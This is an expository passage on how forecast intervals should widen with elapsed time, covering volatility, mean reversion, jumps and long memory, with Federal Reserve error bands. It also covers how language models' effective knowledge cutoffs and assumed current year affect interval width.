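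Prediction intervals can also have the right coverage overall while being too narrow in some seasons and too wide in others. In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, Cho and Matteson (2026) examined forecasting models trained on large collections of numerical series, including Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM. On daily hires from the Capital Bikeshare scheme, the models' errors were largest in summer. The coverage of their 80% intervals, measured over 100 forecasts at a time, fell below 60% in some periods. Across several datasets, overall coverage was often close to 80% because intervals that were too wide at quiet times offset those that were too narrow at volatile times. Cho and Matteson improve the intervals by fitting a GARCH model to the recent errors and rescaling the intervals to match. A language model answering from memory can't do this because it has no record of its errors after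 its training cutoff, so for bike hires it would do better to widen the interval according to the month in the question.

In a GARCH model, volatility eventually returns to its old level, but in reality it sometimes doesn't. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, give the example of someone forecasting American economic growth per person in 1946. The standard deviation of yearly growth had been 7.8% since 1901, but it fell to 2.4% from 1947 to 2014. A 67% interval based on the earlier data would have put average growth over the next 46 years between 0.1% and 3.7%. With the later volatility, which the forecaster could not have known, the interval would have been 1.3% to 2.4%. Average growth turned out to be 2.1%, inside both intervals.

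### Quantities that stay fixed until someone revises them

A minimum wage stays at one figure until a government changes it. If revisions come at random, at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in h years is

e^(−λh)

This is the same calculation as for the minister who might leave office, but here the size of the change also matters. With 0.3 revisions a year, the chance of no change stays above 90% for 4.2 months, during which the old figure alone is a valid 90% interval. The chance of no change falls to 70% after fourteen months and 30% after four years.

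A single figure can be valid without being the best answer. The interval score rewards leaving a 5% chance of a value above the interval and a 5% chance of one below. If rises and cuts are equally likely, both limits should stay at the old figure for the full 4.2 months. But minimum wages rarely fall. If every revision is a rise, the upper limit should move after only two months, when the chance of a revision passes 5%, and the lower limit should stay at the old figure for about ten years.

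If the wage is $12.00 and every revision adds 10%, the growth curve rises in steps. For the first two months, the interval contains only $12.00. It then runs from $12.00 to $13.20 until just after fourteen months. The upper limit is then $14.52 until about two years and nine months, and $15.97 until four and a half years. Varying the size of the revisions would round off the steps, but the curve would still start flat, unlike a square-root curve. Sporting records behave similarly, since they can only improve and may stand for years.

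The variance shows none of this, because for changes of this kind it is λh times the average squared change and so grows in proportion to h, as a random walk's does. If a licence fee moves up or down by 10% with equal chances, again 0.3 times a year, its standard deviation after fourteen months is 5.9%, and a normal 90% interval extends 9.7% either side of the old fee. (The percentages here are changes in the logarithm.) That is just short of a single revision, so the interval contains the true fee only 73% of the time. Widening it by 0.3 points each way raises the coverage to 98%. The distribution resembles a normal one only after many revisions, and at 0.3 a year even ten revisions take 33 years.

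Revisions often follow a calendar, so a constant rate of revision is a poor assumption. The British minimum wage, for example, normally changes every April. A known figure is therefore unlikely to have changed before the next April and almost certain to have changed after it, so anyone estimating the current figure needs to know how many Aprils have passed.

Müller and Watson tested how much occasional jumps affect intervals based on normal distributions. In one set of simulations, the mean growth rate of labour productivity jumped on average once every ten years or once every 65 years. Their standard 90% intervals for growth over the following 32 years contained the outcome 94% of the time without jumps, and between 85% and 93% of the time with them. Jumps in volatility alone made almost no difference in one set of simulations, where coverage never fell below 92%. In another, resembling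 American inflation, coverage was only 81% without jumps and fell as low as 73% with them. These were forecasts of long averages, which smooth out single jumps, unlike a forecast of the minimum wage on one particular day.

### Changes that persist

In Farmer and Lafond's data on technology costs, part of each year's shock carried over into the next. This made uncertainty grow faster, but still in proportion to √h at long horizons. If shocks carry over for longer, growth can be closer to a straight line for the first few years. Consumer prices are the most familiar example, because the price level accumulates all past inflation even if inflation itself reverts to its mean. With Lunsford and West's median φ of 0.62, an unexpected extra point of inflation this year leads to a further 0.62 points next year and 0.38 the year after, and all of these increases remain in the price level.

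After two years, the standard deviation of the price level is therefore 1.90 times its one-year value, and after three years it is 2.76 times that value. The √h rule would give 1.41 and 1.73. A language model one to three years past its cutoff should widen its interval for anything that follows general prices almost in proportion to elapsed time.

With a fixed φ below one, the carry-over eventually dies out and the curve returns to the square-root shape. In models with long memory it never quite does. The correlation between changes falls so slowly with the time between them that the variance grows as

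σ²h^(2H)

and the width as h^H. The number H is called the Hurst exponent. At H = 0.5 this is the random walk. At 0.7, the interval becomes 2.6 times as wide when the elapsed time quadruples, instead of twice as wide, and at 1 the width is proportional to time.

Müller and Watson built their intervals around this kind of persistence. They describe persistence in the growth rate with a parameter d, and the interval for the level at horizon h then widens roughly as h^(d + 0.5). For American inflation since 1947, the best-fitting d is 0.65, so the interval for the price level should widen faster than in proportion to time. For growth in GDP per person, values from −0.4 to 0.2 all fit reasonably well but imply very different widths over 25 years. Müller and Watson therefore averaged over values from −0.4 to 1, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. They also used only a dozen slow-moving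 averages of each series, on the grounds that quarter-to-quarter movements can mislead about the long run.

Their intervals are for average yearly growth. The last column below gives the width for the logarithm of the level, which is the width of their interval multiplied by the number of years. Going from 10 years to 25 would multiply that width by 1.6 under the √h rule and by 2.5 under proportional growth.

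| Quantity (United States) | 90% interval for yearly growth over 10 years | Over 25 years | Widening of the interval for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | 0.3% to 3.7% | 0.7% to 3.0% | 1.7 times |
| Shares after inflation, data since 1926 | −3.9% to 18.4% | −0.2% to 15.2% | 1.7 times |
| Shares after inflation, post-war data | −3.1% to 21.0% | −2.0% to 20.1% | 2.3 times |
| Consumer prices | −1.2% to 6.0% | −1.8% to 6.5% | 2.9 times |
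| Population | 0.4% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 1.3% | about 3 times |

GDP per person is close to a random walk with a trend, but consumer prices and population are far from one. The two rows for shares differ mainly because the longer history shows less persistence, so the choice of data can matter as much as the choice of formula. Population is unusual because its interval starts very small and grows very fast. After a year or two, a model's recall error will probably be the larger problem.

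There is too little history to test 25-year forecasts properly, so Müller and Watson ran a scaled-down test on daily data. They used 260 days of US Treasury bill rates to forecast the average over the next 130 days, and repeated this across data from 1954 to 2014. Nominal 90% intervals that ignored persistence contained the outcome 24% of the time. Intervals that averaged over d did so 73% of the time, and a widened version 85%. Allowing for persistence helped, but even the widened intervals were slightly too narrow.

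Unknown parameters have a similar effect to persistence. The previous section showed that uncertainty about an estimated trend adds a term in h² to the variance. Pastor and Stambaugh (2009), in *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, asked what happens when an investor is uncertain about more than the trend. According to conventional wisdom, shares are safer over long periods because bad years tend to precede better ones. Historically, the per-year variance of thirty-year returns is only 0.28 times that of one-year returns.

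Pastor and Stambaugh used American returns from 1802 to 2007 and separated the investor's uncertainty into five parts. The first is the ordinary unpredictable change from year to year. The second, mean reversion, reduces the total, and at thirty years its effect is larger than all the variance that remains. The other three increase the total: the expected return may change in future, nobody knows exactly what it is now, and the parameters of the whole process are only estimates. Together these three outweigh mean reversion. The variance per year came out about 45% higher at thirty years than at one, and about 80% higher at fifty, so the interval should be about 20% wider than √h implies at thirty years and about 34% wider at fifty.

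This result is compatible with a historical ratio of 0.28. In their analysis, there is a 63% chance that the true thirty-year ratio is below one, so the evidence does favour the conventional view. But the less likely possibilities include some very high ratios, which raise the average to 1.34. An investor can reasonably think that shares are probably steadier in the long run and still need a wider interval, because the interval has to allow for the chance that this view is wrong.

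The result depends on the assumptions. With data from 1952 onward, the fifty-year ratio is 0.6 if the investor can work out the expected return exactly from dividend yields and similar indicators, and 1.3 to 1.4 if those indicators are imperfect. Ruling out a negative expected premium for shares can also reverse the finding, since it removes some of the uncertainty about expected returns. Pastor and Stambaugh deliberately left out changes in volatility, which can make the long run look safer for reasons unrelated to their question. In the autumn of 2008, for instance, almost any investor would have expected calmer markets later on. The effect they found builds up over decades, so it gives little reason to adjust a language model's share-price interval when the model is only a year or two out of date.

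### Which formula for which quantity

The random walk is hard to improve on for share prices over short periods. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) compared eleven forecasting models on five large American companies over 20 business days. The gains over a forecast of no change were tiny, and statistically significant for only two companies. This supports centring the interval on the last known price.

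| Kind of quantity | Suitable model | Growth curve |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Random walk in logarithms, with GARCH for the first few months | Square root, after an early stretch that depends on recent volatility |
| Technology costs | Random walk with a trend and some carry-over | Square root at first, steeper once uncertainty about the trend matters |
| Unemployment, inflation rates | Mean reversion | Rises, then levels off, while the centre moves toward the mean |
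| Interest rates, real exchange rates | Slow mean reversion or a random walk | Close to a square root for several years |
| Consumer price level, population | Persistent growth rate | Roughly proportional to time, or faster |
| Minimum wages, official fees, sporting records | Occasional jumps | Flat at first, then rising in steps |

A quantity can belong in more than one row. Rents follow general prices over several years, but a single tenant's rent stays fixed until the lease comes up for renewal.

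The evidence doesn't settle which model is right for short-term interest rates, so they illustrate how much the choice of model matters. Half of Lunsford and West's estimates of φ for these rates lie between 0.80 and 0.96. Suppose the rate was 5% at the remembered date, the long-run mean is 3%, and the unpredictable change over one year has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points in every model. The long-memory row also assumes there was no recent run of rises or falls to extend.

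| Model | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reversion, φ = 0.80 | 2.1% to 7.1% | 0.5% to 7.6% | −0.9% to 7.3% |
| Mean reversion, φ = 0.90 | 2.3% to 7.3% | 0.6% to 8.3% | −1.6% to 9.0% |
| Random walk | 2.5% to 7.5% | 0.7% to 9.3% | −2.8% to 12.8% |
| Long memory, H = 0.7 | 2.5% to 7.5% | −0.3% to 10.3% | −7.4% to 17.4% |

After one year, the intervals are equally wide by construction, and their centres differ by less than half a percentage point. The widest interval is one and a half times as wide as the narrowest after three years, and three times as wide after ten. Some of the ten-year limits are implausible, because people would hold cash long before interest rates reached −7%, so forecasters have to use common sense to correct the formula that far ahead.

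Over the one or two years that matter most for language models, the volatility estimate makes more difference than the choice between reversion and a random walk. Raising the standard deviation from 1.5 points to 2 would widen every interval in the table by a third. At three years, the random walk's interval is only 10% wider than that of the reverting model with φ at 0.90, an error that would barely change the interval score. Quantities that jump are the exception, because the formulas for them differ most in the first few months.

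## Estimating the growth rate from past changes and past errors

Most of the volatilities in the examples so far are invented. For a real quantity, a forecaster can get a width by measuring how much the quantity changes from one period to the next and scaling that up with a suitable formula. Alternatively, the forecaster can look up how far the quantity moved after three months, a year or three years, and use those distances directly.

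### Scaling up past changes

Suppose a city's average rent is $2,000 at the training cutoff, and its last six yearly changes, in logarithms, were 5%, 1%, 6%, −2%, 5% and 3%. The average, 3%, is the estimated trend. The six changes differ from this average by 2, −2, 3, −5, 2 and 0 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 46. Dividing by five rather than six, because the average came from the same six numbers, gives 9.2. The square root, 3.0% a year, is the estimated volatility.

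Fourteen months later, the centre of the interval is $2,071. The plain √h rule gives a 90% interval of $1,963 to $2,186. Allowing for the uncertain trend and using the Student t multiplier for so few changes (2.015 instead of 1.645) widens the interval by about a third, to between $1,927 and $2,226.

Six changes are very few for estimating a volatility. If the changes are normally distributed, each squared change has a mean of σ² and a standard deviation of √2 × σ². Averaging n independent ones divides that standard deviation by √n, so the estimated variance has a relative error of √(2/n). Taking the square root halves a small relative error, which leaves the volatility with a relative error of about

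1/√(2n)

The relative error is 29% for six changes, 16% for twenty and 5% for two hundred. The true volatility of the rent could easily be 2% or 4%. Volatility is even harder to estimate for quantities with occasional very large moves. If the average fourth power of the changes is nine times σ⁴, instead of three times as in a normal distribution, the relative error doubles.

Using monthly figures would cut the relative error in the volatility to 8%, because six years contain 72 monthly changes. It would not improve the estimate of the trend, which depends only on the first and last values. The forecaster would also have to scale from one month to fourteen months, which works only if the formula correctly describes how monthly changes add up. If it doesn't, even a very precise volatility estimate from monthly data can give the wrong width for a year.

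### Measuring errors at each elapsed time

The alternative is to treat every past month as a starting date, forecast no change, and record how wrong that forecast was after one month, three months and so on. The root mean squared error (RMSE) at each elapsed time then replaces σ√h, and the 90% interval is the last value plus or minus 1.645 times the RMSE. This method needs no formula for growth, because the errors already include the effects of persistence, reversion and jumps.

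Grob and colleagues built their no-change benchmark for inflation this way. They centred each forecast on the latest yearly inflation rate and took its variance from the squared errors of all earlier no-change forecasts over the same number of months. They chose not to set the variance at h times the one-month variance. The table gives the RMSEs, in percentage points, for evaluation periods ending in April 2025. The last column gives the errors the √h rule would have predicted from the one-month RMSE.

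| Region and start of evaluation | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months by the √h rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1986 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 1.27 | 1.86 | 1.38 |
| Euro area, 2010 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 1.40 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| Switzerland, 2000 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 1.25 | 0.99 |

The errors grew faster than √h in all three regions. If the errors were normally distributed, a 90% interval scaled by √h from one month to twelve would have contained the outcome about 78% of the time in the United States, 81% in Switzerland and only 60% in the euro area.

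Over h months, up to twelve, the yearly inflation rate gains h new monthly price changes and loses h old ones. If monthly price changes were independent with variance s², the change in the yearly rate would have variance 2hs², so its typical size would grow with √h. The way statisticians calculate yearly inflation therefore doesn't explain growth faster than √h. Faster growth means that high monthly inflation tends to follow high monthly inflation.

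The same arithmetic suggests that no-change is not the best forecast a year ahead, since the old monthly changes that will drop out are already known. The study also tested a random forest (a machine-learning method) that used a longer stretch of past inflation. Its twelve-month RMSE in the United States was 1.34, 28% below the no-change forecast's, and in Switzerland its RMSE was 31% below. At one month, the random forest did worse than no-change in both countries. A well-informed forecaster could therefore justify an interval narrower than the no-change benchmark at twelve months, but probably not at one.

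When a quantity has a clear trend, as rents do, the errors of a no-change forecast include the trend. The forecaster should estimate the trend first and measure errors around the trend forecast. Otherwise the interval will be too wide and centered on the wrong value.

### The Federal Reserve's error bands

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also estimates its uncertainty from past errors, though it uses the errors of professional forecasts. Since late 2007, its interest-rate committee has published average past errors alongside its own economic projections. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) explains the method. The Federal Reserve takes the last 20 years of forecasts from six sources: the committee, the Federal Reserve's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the administration and two surveys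 of private forecasters. It calculates an RMSE for each source at each distance ahead, then averages the RMSEs across the sources.

These are the averages, in percentage points, for forecasts published in the fourth quarter, when the outcomes were those of 1996 to 2015.

| Year forecast | Unemployment rate | Consumer price inflation | Three-month Treasury bill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
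| Next year | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| Two years ahead | 1.49 | 1.07 | 1.94 |
| Three years ahead | 1.90 | 1.02 | 2.41 |

The √h rule implies that errors grow by a factor of 1.73 between one year ahead and three. The Treasury bill rate error grew by almost exactly that factor, the unemployment error grew by a factor of 2.4, and the inflation error hardly grew. (The last row uses only the administration's forecasts.) A single formula would have been badly wrong for at least one of these three quantities. The inflation error levels off here but kept growing in the previous table, partly because these forecasters could predict a return to normal, which a no-change forecast rules out.

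The Federal Reserve (2024) draws the errors as 70% bands around its median projections. Each band extends one RMSE either side of the median, which would contain 68% of outcomes if errors were normal. Multiplying its width by 1.645 gives a 90% interval. With unemployment forecast to stay at 5%, that interval is 3.7% to 6.3% a year ahead and 1.9% to 8.1% three years ahead.

Reifschneider and Tulip also compare the errors with how much the outcomes varied. Over the period, unemployment had a standard deviation of 1.8 points and the Treasury bill rate 2.2, both smaller than the errors in forecasts made three years ahead. Those forecasts were no better than always predicting the period's average, although nobody knew that average in advance.

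Some of the error in interest-rate forecasts was bias. Forecasts made thirteen quarters ahead were 1.8 percentage points too high on average for Treasury bill rates, which accounts for nearly half of their mean squared error. Reifschneider and Tulip expect forecasters to learn from such mistakes. If forecasters have done so, an interval based on the full RMSE is too wide.

The practice may change. Saphir (2026) reports in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* that the chairman, Kevin Warsh, submitted no interest-rate projection in June. The Federal Reserve (2026) still published the committee's projections again in September.

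### How much the past can tell

Twelve-month forecasts made a month apart share eleven months of change, so their errors are nearly the same. A monthly record therefore contains less information than its number of errors suggests. If inflation follows a random walk, the roughly 460 US twelve-month errors in the inflation study contain about as much information as 57 independent ones, and the roughly 164 from the euro area about as much as 20. By the formula above, the RMSEs then have relative errors of about 9% for the US and 16% for the euro area. These relative errors would be larger if changes in inflation were persistent.

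The Federal Reserve has only one error per source per year for each forecast horizon. At three years ahead, twenty of these errors carry as much information as nine or ten independent ones, so the estimate of their typical size has a relative error of about 23%. Adding more forecasters barely helps, because Reifschneider and Tulip found that different forecasters' errors usually have correlations between 0.85 and 0.98.

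A forecaster could take the 5th and 95th percentiles of past errors as limits, instead of assuming a normal distribution. But with twenty independent errors, each limit would depend on one or two observations.

Even a long record of past errors may not reflect current conditions. American forecasters' errors shrank in the mid-1980s and rose again after the financial crisis, especially for economic growth and unemployment. Reifschneider and Tulip point out that using the 1996–2015 figures implicitly assumes one such crisis every twenty years. Once the crisis drops out of the moving window, the published errors will tend to shrink even if another crisis is just as likely as before. The committee's members partly compensate by stating whether they consider uncertainty higher or lower than the historical average. From October 2007 to March 2013, a large majority consistently rated it higher for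 growth and unemployment.

Using all available history instead of a moving window can also cause problems. In the inflation study, the one-month no-change forecasts for America fitted the outcomes poorly in the 1990s, probably because the average still included the turbulent 1970s and made the ranges too wide. The euro area's record began in 2001 and contained mostly mild inflation, and its one-month forecasts failed during the surge after the pandemic. A shorter window would have improved the American forecasts but not the euro area ones.

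### Testing a benchmark on held-out years

A benchmark should be tested on years not used to set it before anyone judges a language model by it. This requires a hindcast like Farmer and Lafond's, scored separately for each elapsed time. Grob and colleagues ran their hindcast month by month, after using the first 40% of each region's data for initial estimates.

Their test works like a running bet against the forecasts, starting with one unit of money. Each month, the bettor stakes the money on the forecasts repeating the kind of error they made before. If the stated probabilities are right, no strategy gains on average, and for one-month forecasts the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%. Against the one-month no-change forecasts, the bettor's total reached about 1,900 units in the United States and 1,200 in the euro area, but never rose far above two in Switzerland.

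The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a conventional test applied here to the whole period, detected neither failure, because it pooled good years with bad ones and errors in opposite directions can cancel. It did reject the American forecasts at three to twelve months, but it assumes independent errors and these forecasts overlap, so the rejection is weaker evidence than it seems. The betting test handles overlap by splitting the forecasts into separate sequences, which makes it less able to detect problems in long-range forecasts.

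A short record is weak evidence about whether intervals have the right coverage. With 20 independent outcomes, the measured coverage of a correct 90% interval has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a benchmark whose true coverage is 80% would often pass a test for 90% coverage.

The Federal Reserve's bands have had only a partial test. They are meant to contain 70% of forecast errors, and the results for the committee's own forecasts since late 2007 are close to that: 72% for economic growth, 78% for unemployment and 75% for inflation. But the width of the bands was calculated from errors in 1996 to 2015, which include most of the same years. The comparison shows that the errors have roughly the expected distribution, but it is little help in judging whether a width fixed in 2007 would have been right.

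### Using only what was known at the cutoff

The benchmark width for a language model should likewise come only from data available at the model's training cutoff, although later outcomes should still count in its score. Suppose a model's training ended in December 2020. The euro area's twelve-month RMSE of 2.43 points includes the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022, and would give a 90% interval of plus or minus 4 points. If the record up to 2020 supported only plus or minus 2, a model that gave that interval would look badly overconfident, when its mistake was failing to predict the surge. If the years after the cutoff had been unusually calm, including them in the benchmark would make a model that followed the earlier record look too cautious.

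A researcher also uses hindsight, though less visibly, by picking the formula or the length of history that best fits the years after the cutoff, even if every volatility comes from earlier data. Reifschneider and Tulip object similarly to simulating uncertainty from an economic model, since economists design and estimate such models with knowledge that forecasters at the time lacked. This is one reason they prefer to use the errors of published forecasts.

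Revisions and publication delays matter too. Before 1999, American forecasters predicted a version of GDP that excluded investment in software. Comparing their forecasts with today's figures would count the change in definition as forecasting error, so Reifschneider and Tulip adjust for it. Consumer price figures change little after publication, so using the data as it stood in 2025, as Grob and colleagues did, does little harm. But a month's price index isn't published until the following month, so a benchmark for a December cutoff should not use December's figure.

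### How wide people's intervals are

People tend to give intervals that are much too narrow. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey examined more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns, collected from company executives over ten years. According to *Research*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, the survey was quarterly and asked chief financial officers to forecast the S&P 500 a year ahead. Each executive gave an interval meant to have an 80% chance of containing the return, but only 36% of the intervals contained it.

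McGraw Hill's *Overconfident CFOs* gives 14.5% as the average figure executives stated and 42.2% as the actual spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles of returns. It doesn't make clear whether 14.5% is the whole width or the distance on each side. The whole width is much more likely, because Alpha Architect (2014) reports that 58% of the executives' intervals implied a volatility below 5.1%, which means a total width of less than 13.5%. If returns were normal, an interval about a third of the right width would contain 34% of outcomes, close to the 36% observed. Under the √h rule, a width of 14.5% would be right for a forecast about six weeks ahead instead of a year.

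When markets were uncertain, the executives lowered the bottom of their intervals, but by too little, and their intervals contained the outcome least often in those periods. Executives who were overconfident about the market also tended to be overconfident about their own companies.

This evidence doesn't show whether people widen their intervals enough as the forecast gets longer. Overconfidence also appears in estimates of things that don't change with time. Graham, Harvey and Payne cite laboratory studies in which people gave too narrow a range for the year of the first hot air balloon flight. The executives' ten-year forecasts were also too narrow, but Alpha Architect notes that they were less so than the one-year ones. If so, their intervals grew proportionally more with the horizon than the real uncertainty did, but started far too narrow. This compares only two horizons in a single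 survey.

Professional economic forecasters show the opposite pattern. Clements (2014), in *Forecast Uncertainty: Ex Ante and Ex Post*, compared the uncertainty that American forecasters stated about inflation and output growth with the size of their later errors. They were overconfident a year or more ahead and underconfident at short range. Their stated uncertainty stayed high as the date approached, although their errors shrank, so it grew too little with the horizon. In the Federal Reserve's figures, the typical error for a year's inflation falls from about 1 percentage point a year in advance to about a quarter of a point in the final quarter, largely because most of the year's prices are known by then.

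Reifschneider and Tulip note that overconfidence persists among experts and among people who have been thoroughly warned about it. They see this as a reason against asking the committee's members to state their own intervals.

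## How much time a model thinks has passed

The formulas so far take the elapsed time as given. A language model often has to supply it, and if it gets the number wrong, a good volatility estimate and the right growth curve won't save the interval. The $100 price with a yearly volatility of 0.20 and no trend has a 90% interval of $85 to $118 after three months. Suppose a model gives that interval when fourteen months have really passed. Each limit is then only

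1.645 × √(3/14) = 0.76

standard deviations from the centre, and 55% of a normal distribution lies within that distance. The volatility cancels out, so the figure is the same for a rent or an exchange rate, provided it follows a random walk and the model recalls the old value exactly.

| Real elapsed time | Correct 90% interval | Coverage of $85 to $118 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $85 to $118 | 90% |
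| 6 months | $79 to $126 | 76% |
| 14 months | $70 to $143 | 55% |
| 24 months | $63 to $159 | 44% |

After fourteen months, an interval sized for three months has an average log interval score 62% worse than the correct interval's. Giving the fourteen-month interval after three months worsens the score by a little over half as many points. A large recall error reduces the effect because it widens the interval from the start. With a recall error of 0.20, the three-month interval still contains the price 79% of the time after fourteen months.

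### Where knowledge of a quantity ends

The developer's stated cutoff is only a stand-in for the date of the last value the model learned, and sometimes a poor one.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's "effective cutoff" for a source as the date that its knowledge of that source actually matches. To measure it for Wikipedia, they collected versions of about 5,000 of the most edited pages for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is low when the model predicts the words well, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff.

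As expected, three families of models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that contains a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, fitted the March 2020 versions best. But RedPajama, whose training text included a March 2023 copy, fitted the versions from 2019 best. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. New crawls of the web pick up many old copies of pages, and the filters that remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly. The training data can therefore contain the latest version of a page once and older versions many times.

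The team could check this only because the training data was public. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from Ai2, the developer of the open OLMo models, Marone says they also analysed some closed models but couldn't verify the results.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, applied the same method to five more models. For the eight models they compared that had training text from 2023, the best-fitting Wikipedia date was on average about four years before their training data ended.

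These models may still have learned some figures that are less than four years old. Perplexity depends on the wording of a whole page, so a model that fits the 2019 version best may have learned a newer population figure from another source. Cheng and colleagues also tested models with training data up to 2020 on New York Times articles, and the effective cutoffs matched the stated ones. Unlike an encyclopedia page, which exists in many versions, a newspaper article keeps its date and text. A model may therefore have learned more recent values for figures that newspapers report than for figures that mostly appear on reference pages.

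Testing models with questions usually reveals smaller gaps, but not always. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about events on particular days. Anthropic gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 5, but the model did no better on these questions than earlier models with a January 2026 cutoff. The same was true of questions about versions of programming packages. The tests were informal, and Shankar describes all the results as estimates.

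The gap also depends on the kind of fact. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.3 70B. Pęzik and colleagues tested the model on questions about news events and found its last drop in accuracy in September 2023. For monthly financial figures, the FinDendro benchmark puts the end of its knowledge in mid-2021. So when Meta released the model in December 2024, its knowledge was about 11, 15 or 41 months old, depending on which date applies to the question. For the $100 price, the interval is $73 to $137 after 11 months and $54 to $184 after 41 months.

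### What models claim to know

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinDendro, a dataset of 2,226 dated American facts from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic figures, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. In one version of each question, the model has to pick the right value. In another, every value is listed twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing, so the model has to pick one of these along with the value.

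To measure knowledge, Qian and colleagues left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. On the remaining 1,340 facts, where chance accuracy is about 27%, GPT-5 picked the right answer 76% of the time. It claimed to know only 38% of the full set. These percentages cover different sets of facts, but GPT-5 also picked the right value for 61% of the facts it said it didn't know, so the mismatch is real. It was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59% of the time but claimed to know the answer only 5% of the time. If GPT-5's intervals follow its claims, they will be too wide for past prices it remembers.

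Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite problem. Its claims of knowledge continued for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to about chance.

| Model | Measured knowledge ends | Claims of knowledge end | Cutoff the model gives | Cutoff the developer gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
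| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

Suppose Llama is asked for a share price three months after its claimed knowledge cutoff, and gives an interval sized for three months. Its measured cutoff was 24 months before the question, so by the table at the start of this section, the interval would contain the price 44% of the time.

That is probably too pessimistic. The four options for each figure are only about one typical monthly change apart, so a model could know a share price to within 20% and still get most of these questions wrong. Llama's rough knowledge of prices may therefore extend well past the middle of 2021. The measured dates also depend on the threshold below which accuracy or claims count as having ended. With a different threshold, GPT-4o's gap grows from one quarter to six, while Llama's stays at six or seven.

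When asked for their cutoff, models often give a date that is too early. Pęzik and colleagues list 23 models for which the developer gives a cutoff. Seventeen gave an earlier date when asked, and the other six gave the same date. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, almost three years before its stated cutoff of July 2024. The effect on an interval depends on whether the prompt contains today's date. If it does, a cutoff that is too early makes the elapsed time too long. If it doesn't, and the model estimates today's date from its supposed cutoff, it will probably place today too early as well.

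A model could look up its cutoff if it could tell which model it was. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models to identify themselves without a system prompt, the hidden instructions that normally tell a chat assistant its name. They could name their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their size or version. With web access and the ability to run code to test themselves, they learned little about their own abilities. Most of what they did learn came from finding their cutoff and assuming they were released after it. Variengien calls these "quick experimental results" and suggests that models' descriptions of themselves come largely from training text about older models. That would also explain why so many of them name an old cutoff.

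### What year models take it to be

The date of the question is often missing too. When Shankar asked models for today's date, their answers roughly followed the dates when their factual knowledge ended. Shankar left out recent OpenAI models because OpenAI's programming interface adds the real date to every request. A model that assumes today is its cutoff date allows for no change since then, so recall error is its only source of uncertainty. With a recall error of 0.05, its interval for the $100 price would be $92 to $109. After fourteen months, that interval would contain the price 29% of the time.

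Van Adrichem and colleagues used two methods to measure what year models assume it is. The first relies on verb tense. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was", but should use "will" if the year is in the future. The researchers tried every year from 1950 to 2050 and recorded the first for which present and future forms were more likely than past ones. They tested 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The year implied by tense differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. It was too early for eight models, exact for four and too late for one.

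The other test prompts the model directly for the current year, using ten prompts such as a request for a story that starts with the year. Base models answered inconsistently. OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time, the year its training data ended. Fine-tuning on conversations with every year shifted by a fixed amount moved the answer by nearly the same amount.

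The two answers now agreed, but the model produced them through different processes. In OLMo2-7B, the choice of tense depended on a signal at the position of the year in the sentence, and copying in the signal from a sentence about another year changed the tense. This process resembled the way models recall facts. For the direct question, the important parts of the network varied with the phrasing, and van Adrichem and colleagues found no consistent mechanism.

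The researchers then tried to change what year the model takes it to be. They fine-tuned OLMo2-1B on conversations that began with a statement of the current year, and tested it with statements naming each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model declared the stated year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its use of tense matched the stated year only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Of nine other models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, seven also matched the stated year more often when declaring it than on tense. The other two, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5-2B, did better on tense but matched the stated year less than 40% of the time on either test. Qwen3.5-27B did best, with 100% for the declared year and 53.3% for the tense-implied year. No other model got above 40% on tense. Editing the model's weights could change either the declared year or the tense-implied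 year, but not both at once.

Most of those 351 years are decades or centuries from anything the model has read about, whereas a deployed model only needs to move its date forward by a year or two. The tense-implied year reached 2029 when the prompt named that year. The 1.7% therefore probably overstates how hard a realistic update would be.

FinDendro shows a similar split with a larger model, where an instruction changed how the model described its answers much more than the answers themselves. Telling GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before each fact reduced how often it claimed to already know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed (76% before, 75% after).

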